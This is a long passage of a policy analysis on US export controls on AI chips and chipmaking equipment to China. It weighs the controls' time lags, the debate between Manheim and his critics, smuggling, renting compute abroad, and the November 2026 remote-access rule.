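The sales leave China with more compute than it would otherwise have until 2033, when lost domestic production cancels out the imports. Even this result depends on the generous assumption that sales discourage investment enough that Chinese fabs eventually lose more output than China imports. If each unit of imported compute displaced at most one unit of Chinese compute, sales could never reduce China's total.

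Washington could instead sell chips for a few years and stop before the critical date. If sales in the example ended after 2030, China would still have 30 units of imported compute at the end of 2032, just enough to make up for the Chinese chips never built. Stopping would therefore bring the break-even point forward by only one year. For a cut-off to leave China worse off at the critical date, Washington would have to predict that date more than two years ahead and end sales despite lobbying from Nvidia and its customers. Smaller sales would leave China with less compute, but they would also do less to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips.

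In 2026 Beijing itself limited the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that American licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Washington had approved ten buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so the full allowance could have been about a million chips. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, and Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips.

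The episode tested Thompson's plan only in part, because the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip and Huawei remained shut out of TSMC. But it showed that China cannot become dependent on American chips unless Beijing allows it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had made this objection when Washington cleared the H20, arguing that the hope of keeping China dependent conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. White House officials read Beijing's reluctance as a sign that imports would weaken Chinese chipmakers. Both may be right, since Beijing will limit chip imports if it fears they will make China dependent.

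Renting, the option McGuire was open to, would leave no chips behind in China. Leicht doubts China would accept this, because it would not want to run its economy on data centres that another country could shut down. The US has since restricted renting with a November 2026 rule that, as Morrison Foerster explains, requires a licence for controlled chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

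## The case that controls come too late or wear off too soon

Advocates of chip controls and of equipment controls agree that denying China the right product will affect who leads in AI. David Manheim doubted this in *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, the 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay that drew Wildeford's comment about numbers of AI agents. The essay argues that if powerful AI comes soon, it is too late to change where the chips and factories are, and that if it comes late, controlling chip production will not decide the outcome, because the winner will be the country that benefits most from using AI.

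The first half of the dilemma rests on construction times. New fabs and power plants take about a decade to change a country's position, so a policy to build them could do little before 2028. Manheim added that control of the chips matters only if humanity survives the arrival of such AI. For the second half, he used a forecast in which AI adds 1 to 5 percent to annual economic growth by 2030. That growth could give the West a lasting advantage if it kept the gains to itself, but he expected the technology to spread everywhere well before the difference in growth became decisive.

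Manheim in effect argued that no important date falls between when a control starts to work and when it wears off. But his essay moved between two policies, building fabs at home and refusing to sell chips abroad, and only the first takes years of construction. Much of the later debate depended on this difference.

### Chips go where they earn most

Manheim thinks of AI chips as capital, which moves to wherever it earns the highest return. A government can hold capital back for a while, but only with increasing effort. He cites the economists' saying that a ban is usually just a large tax. A ban raises the price buyers pay, and smuggling continues as long as it is profitable enough.

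Even so, a large tax can substantially reduce China's compute. A Chinese developer with a fixed budget who pays double for smuggled chips gets half as many. Calling a ban a tax therefore doesn't establish how much it reduces China's compute.

Cheap electricity, in Manheim's view, could also make up for weaker chips. A chip that does a quarter as much work per unit of energy is still the better choice for inference if electricity costs less than a quarter of the Western price. This is true of the electricity bill alone. The full cost of a piece of work is roughly

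cost = *k* + *e* × *p*,

where *k* is the price of the chip spread over all the work it does, *e* is the energy the work takes and *p* is the price of electricity. Suppose a Western operator pays 80 cents for chips and 20 cents for power. A Chinese operator with free electricity would still pay more if its chips cost over a dollar for the same work. Wildeford's reply was more practical: cheap energy does not help a country that cannot get enough chips.

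Manheim then asked who would use the data centres. He thought their location matters little, except in businesses such as high-frequency trading, where tiny delays cost money. Even if China made every chip and had power at half the price, OpenAI could attract computing capacity by paying twice as much as Chinese companies. He expected the gains to go to whoever put AI to the best use. If Chinese factories are allowed to automate with AI agents and American ones are not, China gets the growth wherever the chips are. He concluded that the real race is to deregulate and grow the economy, though he also thought AI's dangers to the public called for some regulation.

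### What the critics changed

Wildeford objected that timelines are a range, and that China probably cannot catch up in chipmaking during the decade or so between the two extremes. He also thought Manheim was wrong to separate owning chips from using AI. A country short of chips can serve fewer users, so more of them will rely on American models, perhaps in American data centres.

Manheim replied that he had meant a spectrum. For the very shortest timelines, he thought only the brief leads of particular companies could still matter. He granted that the location of the leading companies matters a lot if AI takes off in two to six years. But fabs planned in 2025 would not open until around 2029, and he expected Chinese companies to evade a chip embargo by smuggling or by renting through proxies. After 2035, he expected Chinese investment to swamp Western production.

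Events have partly supported his argument about renting. Tech Policy Press describes a Shanghai start-up that used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, through an arrangement in Indonesia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring such access under export controls, and the Commerce Department's November rule now restricts it.

Manheim's prediction about investment is harder to judge. Erich Grunewald, the other main critic, cited a forecast by the industry association SEMI that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Manheim answered that the balance would shift over a decade, because Beijing is willing to subsidise the industry and can wait longer for returns.

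Grunewald's most effective objection was that chip controls and equipment controls need separate treatment. He estimated that new chip controls affect AI systems within one to two years and new equipment controls within about five. Manheim accepted this, so the first half of his dilemma, that controls come too late, no longer applies to chips unless the critical date is almost here. It still largely applies to new equipment controls because, as Manheim pointed out, an effect that begins in 2030 is no use to people who expect the decisive events by 2029 or 2030. It does not apply to older equipment controls. Grunewald noted that the 2019 ban on EUV machines was already limiting SMIC, and therefore Huawei's AI chips, by 2023.

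Manheim also conceded that chips are less interchangeable than he had assumed. Buyers cannot reliably check a finished chip for hidden backdoors, so American and Chinese companies will prefer different suppliers. He had thought that Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy. Grunewald replied that big developers want their own data centres for cost and control, that Washington could cut off access to rented chips, and that a government can seize data centres on its territory in a conflict. Manheim said these points had changed his view substantially.

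They still disagree about what owning compute is worth. Manheim compares it to oil, which he thinks enriched the countries that used it to build industry more than those that pumped or refined it. Grunewald answers that armies in the Second World War also needed oil to fight. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* also compares compute to oil, citing the Allies' oil advantage over Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, over Japan. It argues that advanced AI chip production is even more concentrated than oil production was. The example should also worry advocates of denial, because the embargo helped push Japan into attacking the United States within months.

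In his addenda to the essay, Manheim wrote that Grunewald's points should materially change its conclusions. He thought export controls on chips would probably matter, but he was still not persuaded that policy on chip production would. He called the question "very much unclear" and asked for explicit models of how each policy relates to timelines and risks.

### Whether denial makes a deal harder

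These concessions did not address Manheim's worry that fights over hardware will damage the cooperation that short timelines would require. In *alesziegler's quick takes*, a pseudonymous forum user develops that worry into a case for easing chip controls. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may be close, alesziegler wants an immediate international pause in AI development. alesziegler argues that rivalry between the United States and China is plausibly the biggest obstacle to a pause, and that chip controls make Chinese leaders more suspicious.

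Wildeford thinks an American lead would push China towards a pause, but alesziegler expects China to insist on equal terms, because its official history emphasizes a century of humiliation by more advanced powers. The larger the American lead, the more the United States would give up by accepting an equal limit, so the better the controls worked, the less Washington would want the deal. According to alesziegler, this may be why the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up. But in 1963, when the American arsenal was still several times larger, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

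alesziegler would ease the controls even if superintelligence were a century away, though with less confidence. Governments usually reserve heavy trade restrictions for pariah states, and the fear of becoming one discourages countries from starting wars. If China faces such restrictions anyway, it has less to lose by attacking a neighbour. But governments also refuse to sell advanced weapons to many countries they otherwise trade with normally, so the argument depends on whether AI chips are more like weapons or, as alesziegler thinks, more like steel and oil.

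### Triolo's case for much narrower controls

Similar doubts lead Triolo to propose a policy in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026. Its title refers to the Biden administration's promise to put strict controls on a few critical technologies. Triolo, who works for the Asia Society and for a consultancy that advises companies on China, thinks the controls now cover far too much. In October 2022 Washington set the threshold for advanced logic chips at 16 and 14 nanometres, although leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. He regards export controls as "temporary instruments" at best, because Chinese engineers will find other ways to get the performance they need.

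Triolo would reset the threshold for manufacturing controls at 3 or 2 nanometres. He would set the threshold for AI chips at Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in late 2026, or at Feynman, due in 2028. He would lift all controls on memory and on the machines that make it, and have a standing panel of industry experts help update the thresholds.

These changes would take effect at very different speeds. A threshold at Rubin would let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips almost at once. Free trade in high-bandwidth memory would quickly help Huawei, and McGuire considers the memory control the most worrying one to relax. Looser limits on chipmaking machines would add to China's compute only after Chinese fabs had installed the machines and raised their output. If the critical date is close, the first two changes are much riskier than the third.

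Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, makes the timing argument more directly. He wrote that both countries already had enough compute for at least two more generations of models, which would take them into 2027. He added that some supporters of controls admitted a clear American advantage might take a decade to appear. By then, artificial general intelligence would probably be close or already here, and China's chip industry would have made huge progress. The claim about compute fits the small gap between the best American and Chinese models, but it leaves out the chips needed to run those models for users.

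Triolo also counts Chinese retaliation among the harms of American chip controls. He cites the export licences that Beijing began to require in April 2025 for seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars and missiles. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* attributes the April measure to President Trump's tariffs instead, but it reports that China stopped rare earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chip policy thus seems to have worsened the dispute but not started it.

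Supporters and critics of the controls also point to different results. Lawfare argues that the gap in AI narrowed during three years of restrictions. In 2026, Chinese open-weight models (free for anyone to download and run) accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many developers' models. In late 2024 they had less than 2 percent of the service's traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) judges the controls a success because the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent.

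Both sets of figures can be right. American companies can run a Chinese open-weight model on their own chips, so its popularity is weak evidence of how much compute China has. The compute shares also don't show how much the controls achieved, because IAPS attributes the gap partly to American companies' enormous investments.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese-made machines rose from 25 percent of the chipmaking equipment used in China in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, which is evidence that equipment controls are wearing off. But those figures average across machines for every kind of chip, and the most advanced machines are the hardest to replace.

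Triolo would rather rely on America's strengths in software, research and chipmaking machines, and American toolmakers can stay strong only if they can sell to China. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* takes a similar but gloomier view, concluding that strict and loose controls both fail, which leaves only "running faster". But a government can run faster and restrict China's compute at the same time. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute is what matters, halving China's compute helps as much as doubling America's.

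### Chatham House on chips as a chokepoint

Chatham House, a London institute, published *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) in April, while Congress was considering a bill to make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. It accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute but denies that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smuggling through third countries is reportedly widespread, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Like Manheim, Chatham House also thinks the race increasingly depends on how quickly companies and the public adopt AI.

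IAPS had already answered the point about algorithms much as Amodei did, arguing that developers use the savings to train larger models and serve more users. It also argued that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell off their chips. Beijing did later limit H200 imports, but Chinese companies still wanted the chips.

Chatham House would add more layers of control, arguing that an adversary will find several harder to evade at once. Governments could limit the compute available for training powerful models, check who rents chips in the cloud, and restrict who may query a model and how much. Query limits cannot stop anyone from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded. The other two layers would restrain Chinese developers only while those developers lack enough chips of their own, so both depend on the chip and equipment controls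 that Chatham House considers insufficient.

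## How many years pass before each control affects AI systems

Grunewald estimates that a new chip control takes one to two years to affect AI systems and a new equipment control about five. Each estimate is the sum of several shorter delays. A ban starts to have an effect when the banned product would have come into use, so the lag is the time the product would have taken to get from the seller into a working AI system.

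### From a chip order to a new model

Grunewald allows 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. The total is 12 to 30 months, which he rounds to one to two years. A company that wants chips only to run an existing model can skip the second step, so a ban can limit deployment within a year.

Recent Chinese releases suggest that developing a model can take less time than Grunewald allowed. Developers can improve a finished model through post-training, which is further training that often rewards the model for solving tasks. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the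 new model has the same base as K3 but received substantially more compute in post-training. Neither case shows that the compute came from newly installed chips. But if a developer can turn extra chips into a better model in two or three months, the chip lag could be as short as eight months.

A stockpile delays the effect of a chip ban for as long as it can meet the buyer's needs. CSIS reports that before Washington tightened its rules against Huawei in 2020, the company had built up several years' supply of critical American chips. Chips already in data centres also keep running, so a ban slows the growth of China's compute rather than reducing it.

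### From a chipmaking machine to an AI chip

A chipmaking machine takes longer to affect AI systems than a chip does because it has to produce chips first. The manufacturer has to deliver the machine, and engineers have to install it and adjust the process until enough dies work.

If the machine is for a new fab, the owner also has to build the fab. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 and found that the average time from groundbreaking to production was 682 days worldwide and 701 days, or about 23 months, in China, according to TrendForce. Much of the work is fitting out the building. Semiconductor Digest describes large fabs with 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections to utilities and other systems. It also cites a very large fab that took about 20 months in Taiwan, compared with 38 months for fabs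 in the United States. Builders in China are nearly as fast as those in Taiwan, so TSMC's Arizona plant, which Manheim used as his guide to construction times, is a poor guide to China. That plant took five years from announcement to first production.

The time needed for process tuning is harder to estimate. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, according to CSIS. But it did not start producing Huawei's Ascend chips in growing numbers until the third quarter of 2024, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. In between, SMIC practised on a Huawei phone chip with an area of 107 square millimetres, compared with 665 square millimetres for the Ascend 910B die.

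Size matters because one defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random with density *d*, the yield of a die with area *A* is roughly

yield = e^(−*dA*).

A process that produces working phone chips 90 percent of the time would then produce working Ascend dies only about 52 percent of the time. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's reported 7-nanometre yields below 50 percent, compared with TSMC's 90 percent. The two years between SMIC's early 7-nanometre chips and its Ascend production are probably an upper estimate of the tuning time, because Huawei was also getting dies from TSMC through shell companies and needed SMIC less.

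Even a well-tuned fab takes months to finish a wafer. According to 3DTested, J.P. Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a wafer into finished chips and another two for packaging and assembly. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days for a comparable wafer and 30 to 60 days for packaging. Multi-patterning accounts for much of the difference. But TSMC's early 7-nanometre processes also used immersion machines and were faster, so SMIC may have too few of the better machines or run its fab less efficiently.

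### A change made in January 2027

Grunewald wrote in 2025 that a change to chip controls that year could start to affect Chinese models in about 2027, and a change to equipment controls in about 2030. With the same delays, a change made in January 2027 could start to affect models in early 2029 for chips and early 2032 for equipment.

Adding up the separate steps gives a wider range. The table below uses Grunewald's figures for the time from chips to models and J.P. Morgan's eight months for production. For a new fab, it adds 23 months of construction and up to two years of tuning. For an existing fab, it assumes that delivery and installation take six months and that the process already works.

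| Control introduced in January 2027 | First effect on running models | First effect on new models |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | July 2027 to January 2028 | January 2028 to July 2029 |
| Machines for an existing fab | September 2028 to March 2029 | March 2029 to September 2030 |
| Machines for a new fab | February 2030 to August 2032 | August 2030 to February 2034 |

Grunewald's five-year figure applies to a new fab. A ban on machines that SMIC was about to add to a working production line could affect AI systems in half that time, unless SMIC had spare machines in storage.

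These dates mark when an effect begins, and the effect of an equipment control grows faster than that of a chip control. A chip ban withholds roughly the same number of chips each year, so after three years China has missed three times as many as after one. Each machine withheld by an equipment ban would have kept making chips, so the yearly loss grows as more machines are withheld. Forecasts in 3DTested's article put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If a ban stopped that growth, SMIC's capacity would be 20,000 wafers a month lower after a year, and it would have made 120,000 fewer wafers in total. After three years the total would be 1.08 million, nine times as many, if SMIC would otherwise have kept growing at that pace.

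### Memory and design software

According to Grunewald, controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chip design software take effect more slowly than controls on finished chips but faster than controls on chipmaking machines. A factory adds HBM to an AI chip during packaging, in the last two months of production. Without stockpiles, a ban on HBM would therefore reduce the output of AI chips almost at once and affect data centres within about a year.

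Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in late July that Washington was likely to restrict HBM, and massive Chinese purchases had begun by early August. By December, Huawei had about 11.7 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung had shipped in a single month, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by 3DTested. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to last until the end of 2025. The four months' warning therefore seems to have delayed the control's effect on Huawei by about a year. The research group Epoch AI now considers HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production, which fits that forecast.

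A ban on design software would delay the next chip design but would not affect chips that a fab is already making. Grunewald estimates that designing an AI chip takes 18 months to two years. Production at SMIC takes another eight months and installation 6 to 12, so the effect on running models would begin after about three years. Manheim thinks design takes longer, because Nvidia announced its plans for chips due in late 2028 more than three years ahead.

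### The record since 2019

Without American pressure, China would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, as Miller wrote in AI Frontiers. If the lack of these machines was hampering SMIC by 2023, as Grunewald thinks, the control took about four years to affect chip production alone. Even then, SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but more slowly and at greater cost.

The effect on AI systems took longer, partly because of weak enforcement. Huawei used shell companies to obtain an estimated 2 to 3 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and did not have to rely on SMIC while they lasted. SemiAnalysis calculated that without SMIC's production Huawei would have run out in 2025. SMIC's lack of EUV machines did not fully limit Huawei's supply until then, six years after the Dutch refusal.

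The American equipment rules of October 2022 seem to have worked faster. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but in December 2024 CSIS found that it was still making only low tens of thousands. That suggests the rules affected chip production within about two years, which is plausible because SMIC needed machines more than buildings.

Older forecasts make the 2022 rules look less decisive. As SMIC prepared to start 14-nanometre production in 2019, the consultant Handel Jones predicted that it would have capacity for 70,000 wafers a month at 14, 10 and 7 nanometres by the end of 2021. AnandTech's *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019*, which quotes him, warned that SMIC might struggle to find enough customers for such expensive chips. AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* describes a more modest plan by SMIC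 itself, for a new line making 35,000 wafers a month in a finished building where it was installing the machines. SMIC will reach Jones's figure only in 2027, according to the forecasts 3DTested reports. It was therefore well behind his forecast before the October 2022 rules, which can explain only part of the shortfall.

Chip controls have had less effect than their short lag would suggest. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025, 33 months after the first rules, that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. One reason is that the rules left legal alternatives. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly versions weakened to stay under the American thresholds. Grunewald's figure of one to two years applies only to chips that a rule actually keeps out of China.

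### Starting, keeping and lifting a control

If the critical date is near, the long lag of equipment controls is a reason to doubt new controls, but not old ones such as the refusal to sell China EUV machines. IAPS still counts EUV lithography as a major bottleneck for China. If the critical date falls in 2029, China will have less compute then because it did not receive these machines years earlier.

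Lifting a control also takes time to have an effect. If the Netherlands allowed EUV exports in January 2027, SMIC would have to install the machines and develop a new process around them, and little extra compute would reach Chinese developers before 2030. Keeping the EUV ban in 2027 therefore mostly limits China's compute from 2030 onward. Controls on immersion machines are more urgent, because SMIC could add the machines to existing lines and have more chips in data centres by late 2028 or early 2029. Controls on finished chips are the most urgent, because a decision to sell them could add compute within a year.

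If a government regrets selling AI chips, it can stop, and those already sold will fall behind newer ones in a few years, even if they still work. But chipmaking machines can stay in use for decades, and CSIS points out that the United States cannot effectively take back those it has already sold. Chinese engineers can also take the machines apart to learn how to copy them.

Suppose that chips last five years and machines last 20. One exporter sells China 1 unit of compute a year. Another makes a single sale of machines that can produce 1 unit a year. In both cases, China's stock rises to 5 units and stays there. If the chip exporter stops selling, the stock falls to zero within five years. The machine exporter has no further sales to stop, so the stock stays at 5 units until the machines wear out. Old machines lose some value as chip technology advances, but this can be slow. SMIC uses ASML's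 immersion machines to make AI chips, although TSMC has moved to EUV for its most advanced processes.

A mistake about chips therefore does damage quickly, but the damage fades fairly soon. A mistake about chipmaking machines takes longer to do damage and is very hard to undo. Someone who is unsure when powerful AI will arrive has more reason to be careful with machines, because one whose sale looks harmless for 2029 could still be adding to China's compute in 2040.

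### Why a servicing ban can act sooner

Chipmaking machines need spare parts and skilled repairs, so the seller keeps some influence over them after the sale. A ban on new sales leaves the machines already in Chinese fabs running as before, but a ban on servicing reduces what they can make. The lag for a servicing ban therefore excludes the years needed to build a fab and tune its process.

Suppose a fab has ten immersion machines, all working at full capacity. If one breaks down and nobody can repair it, the fab loses about a tenth of its output. The loss appears quickly because each wafer goes through lithography many times, so the breakdown holds up wafers that are almost finished as well as those that have just started. Packaging takes two months and installation 6 to 12, so data centres would receive fewer chips about 8 to 14 months after the breakdown.

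How soon machines break down without outside servicing is much less certain, because a fab can stock up on parts or train its own engineers. The October 2022 rules already bar American companies from knowingly servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but Chinese companies got around the rules by buying through shell companies, according to CSIS. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing by ASML could affect China's compute years before the bill's ban on new machines does.

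### From compute to better models

A shortage of chips does not automatically produce weaker models. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so researchers can roughly estimate how far behind China is by comparing open models with the best closed ones, which are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, counting from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score, 337, on a combined index of AI capability. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

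Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. In October, its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for somewhat older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By contrast, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four in cybersecurity.

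The choice of test may explain some of this. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private results are probably more accurate. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. That matters for any critical date that depends on AI speeding up research inside the leading companies, which can use their best models before releasing them.

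Even ten months is a small gap for a country with a tenth of America's compute. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a developer with a tenth of the compute would match an American model after

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years,

or 20 months. If its own compute also tripled every year, the wait would be log 10 / log 12 ≈ 0.9 years, or 11 months. This is a rough calculation, because a national lead of ten to one doesn't mean that every American training run is ten times larger. A Chinese company can also put an unusually large share of its chips into one model.

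Distillation could account for much of the rest, because it lets a developer skip many of the experiments behind the stronger model. The developer's delay then depends more on how soon it can collect that model's outputs and finish its own post-training than on how many chips it has. The quick Chinese updates of 2026 suggest that post-training may take only two or three months. They show that a follower could keep the gap short with fairly little compute, though they do not prove that the developers used distillation. If American companies blocked distillation, or stopped releasing their best models, a shortage of chips would probably widen the gap more.

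A shortage is easier to see in how many people can use a model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The company said requests over 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and were approaching its capacity limit (Liu and Zhang 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). DeepSeek had restricted access to its models in early 2025, presumably for the same reason.

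The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) blames the controls more directly, arguing that the lack of EUV machines has left Chinese developers without enough compute to serve users worldwide. The Kimi episode alone cannot show this, because a company can also run short by underestimating demand for a popular product, and American companies were short of capacity too. China's chips are also not always where developers need them. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80 percent of Chinese AI chips may have been idle, many in badly run data centres.

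Chip controls and equipment controls may also affect different kinds of work. Blablová and Rahman report that many Chinese teams run models on Huawei's Ascend chips and save their Nvidia chips for large training runs. Equipment controls limit the supply of Ascend chips, so they would mainly reduce the number of users or AI agents that Chinese companies can serve. A ban on Nvidia chips would also make training harder.

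Open weights partly get around the shortage, because foreign users can run a Chinese model without its developer's data centres. But the Chinese army could hardly send its secret work to a foreign host, and a Chinese developer would not want to run its most valuable research on chips that another government could cut off.

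## Where China gets its AI computing power and what limits it

Chinese companies import some AI chips legally, buy others from smugglers, rent chips in foreign data centres, and buy chips made in China, mostly by Huawei. Chip controls affect imports, smuggling and rental. Equipment controls affect domestic production, as do the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the rules for foreign foundries.

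Nobody outside China knows how much AI computing power the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated from the supply of chips that it has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. A companion ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino reached almost the same figure by working from what Chinese developers need to train their models and serve users.

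The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Corvino found that Chinese developers need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, including 128,000 for training. He then multiplied that total by five because he assumed that only a fifth of China's AI chips are in use on average, with the rest in reserve, in transit or idle between training runs. The result would be 1.4 million if two fifths were in use, and 5.6 million if a tenth were. ChinaTalk says its own figure is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

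### Imports, smuggling and domestic chips in 2026

Grunewald's central estimate was that China would acquire chips equivalent to 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60 percent of this and Huawei's Chinese-made Ascends about 25 percent. Smuggled chips, and Ascends that foreign foundries unlawfully made for Huawei's proxies, would provide the rest. The forecast excludes rented chips.

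| Source | Share of Grunewald's central estimate, in B300-equivalents | Controls that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 190,000 | American chip licences, Beijing's import limits |
| Huawei chips made in China | 80,000 | HBM and equipment controls |
| Smuggled chips and chips made abroad for proxies | 50,000 | Enforcement of chip controls, foundry rules |
| Chips rented abroad | Not counted | Remote access rule of November 2026 |

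Imports have fallen far short of Grunewald's figure, which equals roughly 440,000 H200s because a B300 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200. Beijing has left most of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If five large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and Grunewald was right about the other sources, China would acquire about 150,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That total is at the bottom of his range, and Huawei would supply more than half of it. But if Beijing let in the 600,000 or so chips in Hong Kong, they would add about 260,000 B300-equivalents, more than all the other sources together.

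The US rule of January 2026 sets the terms for legal imports (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter must certify that its chips stay below certain performance limits and supply data to prove it. It must also check its customers, and it may sell China no more than half as much of a product as it sells in the United States. The rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want chips for sites outside China. (The United States counts Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes.) Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* dates the licence requirement for Chinese companies, wherever they are, to November 2023.

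A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get a licence to put H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Until November 2026, however, it could rent the same chips in Kuala Lumpur from a non-Chinese owner.

### How compute gets past the chip controls

Smuggling is the hardest source to measure, but the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers gives some idea of its size. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so that money would buy about 60,000 of them, more than Grunewald expected from smugglers and proxies together in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the servers' value includes more than their AI chips and older chips provide less computing power per dollar. Still, it suggests that one network can smuggle a substantial part of a year's supply.

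Chinese customers could also rent computing power abroad legally, without smuggling chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legality of this to a January 2009 opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in a third country could therefore let a customer in Beijing use a chip that an exporter would have needed a licence to ship there.

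King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated in May that rented American capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI compute. Based on ChinaTalk's total, that would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Grunewald expected China to acquire in all of 2026. King's figure is a scenario that assumes Chinese customers rent a modest share of the American cloud. Even if they rented half as much, China would get more compute from renting than from smuggling.

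Huawei also got round the foundry rules. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Estimates of the number of logic dies Huawei obtained range from 2 million to more than 2.9 million. The higher figure is plausible. If a wafer cost about $10,000, Huawei would have got about 50,000 wafers, each with room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres. Getting 2.9 million working dies from them would require a yield of about 72 percent, which is below the 90 percent that Blablová and Rahman report for TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

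An Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two of these dies and has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100. If four in five packaged chips work, as Epoch AI assumes, 2.9 million dies yield 1.16 million working chips, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. That is about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country, and it came from a failure to identify one customer.

The foundry rules that now guard against this depend on American approval of chip designers, and the approvals have taken longer than planned. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved one of the rules' deadlines from 13 April to 31 December 2026 to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process applications.

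### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and, according to the bureau, wrote the rule.

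The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send AI chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, and it covers later changes of use. For example, an owner who bought chips for European customers may need a licence to rent them to a Chinese company later.

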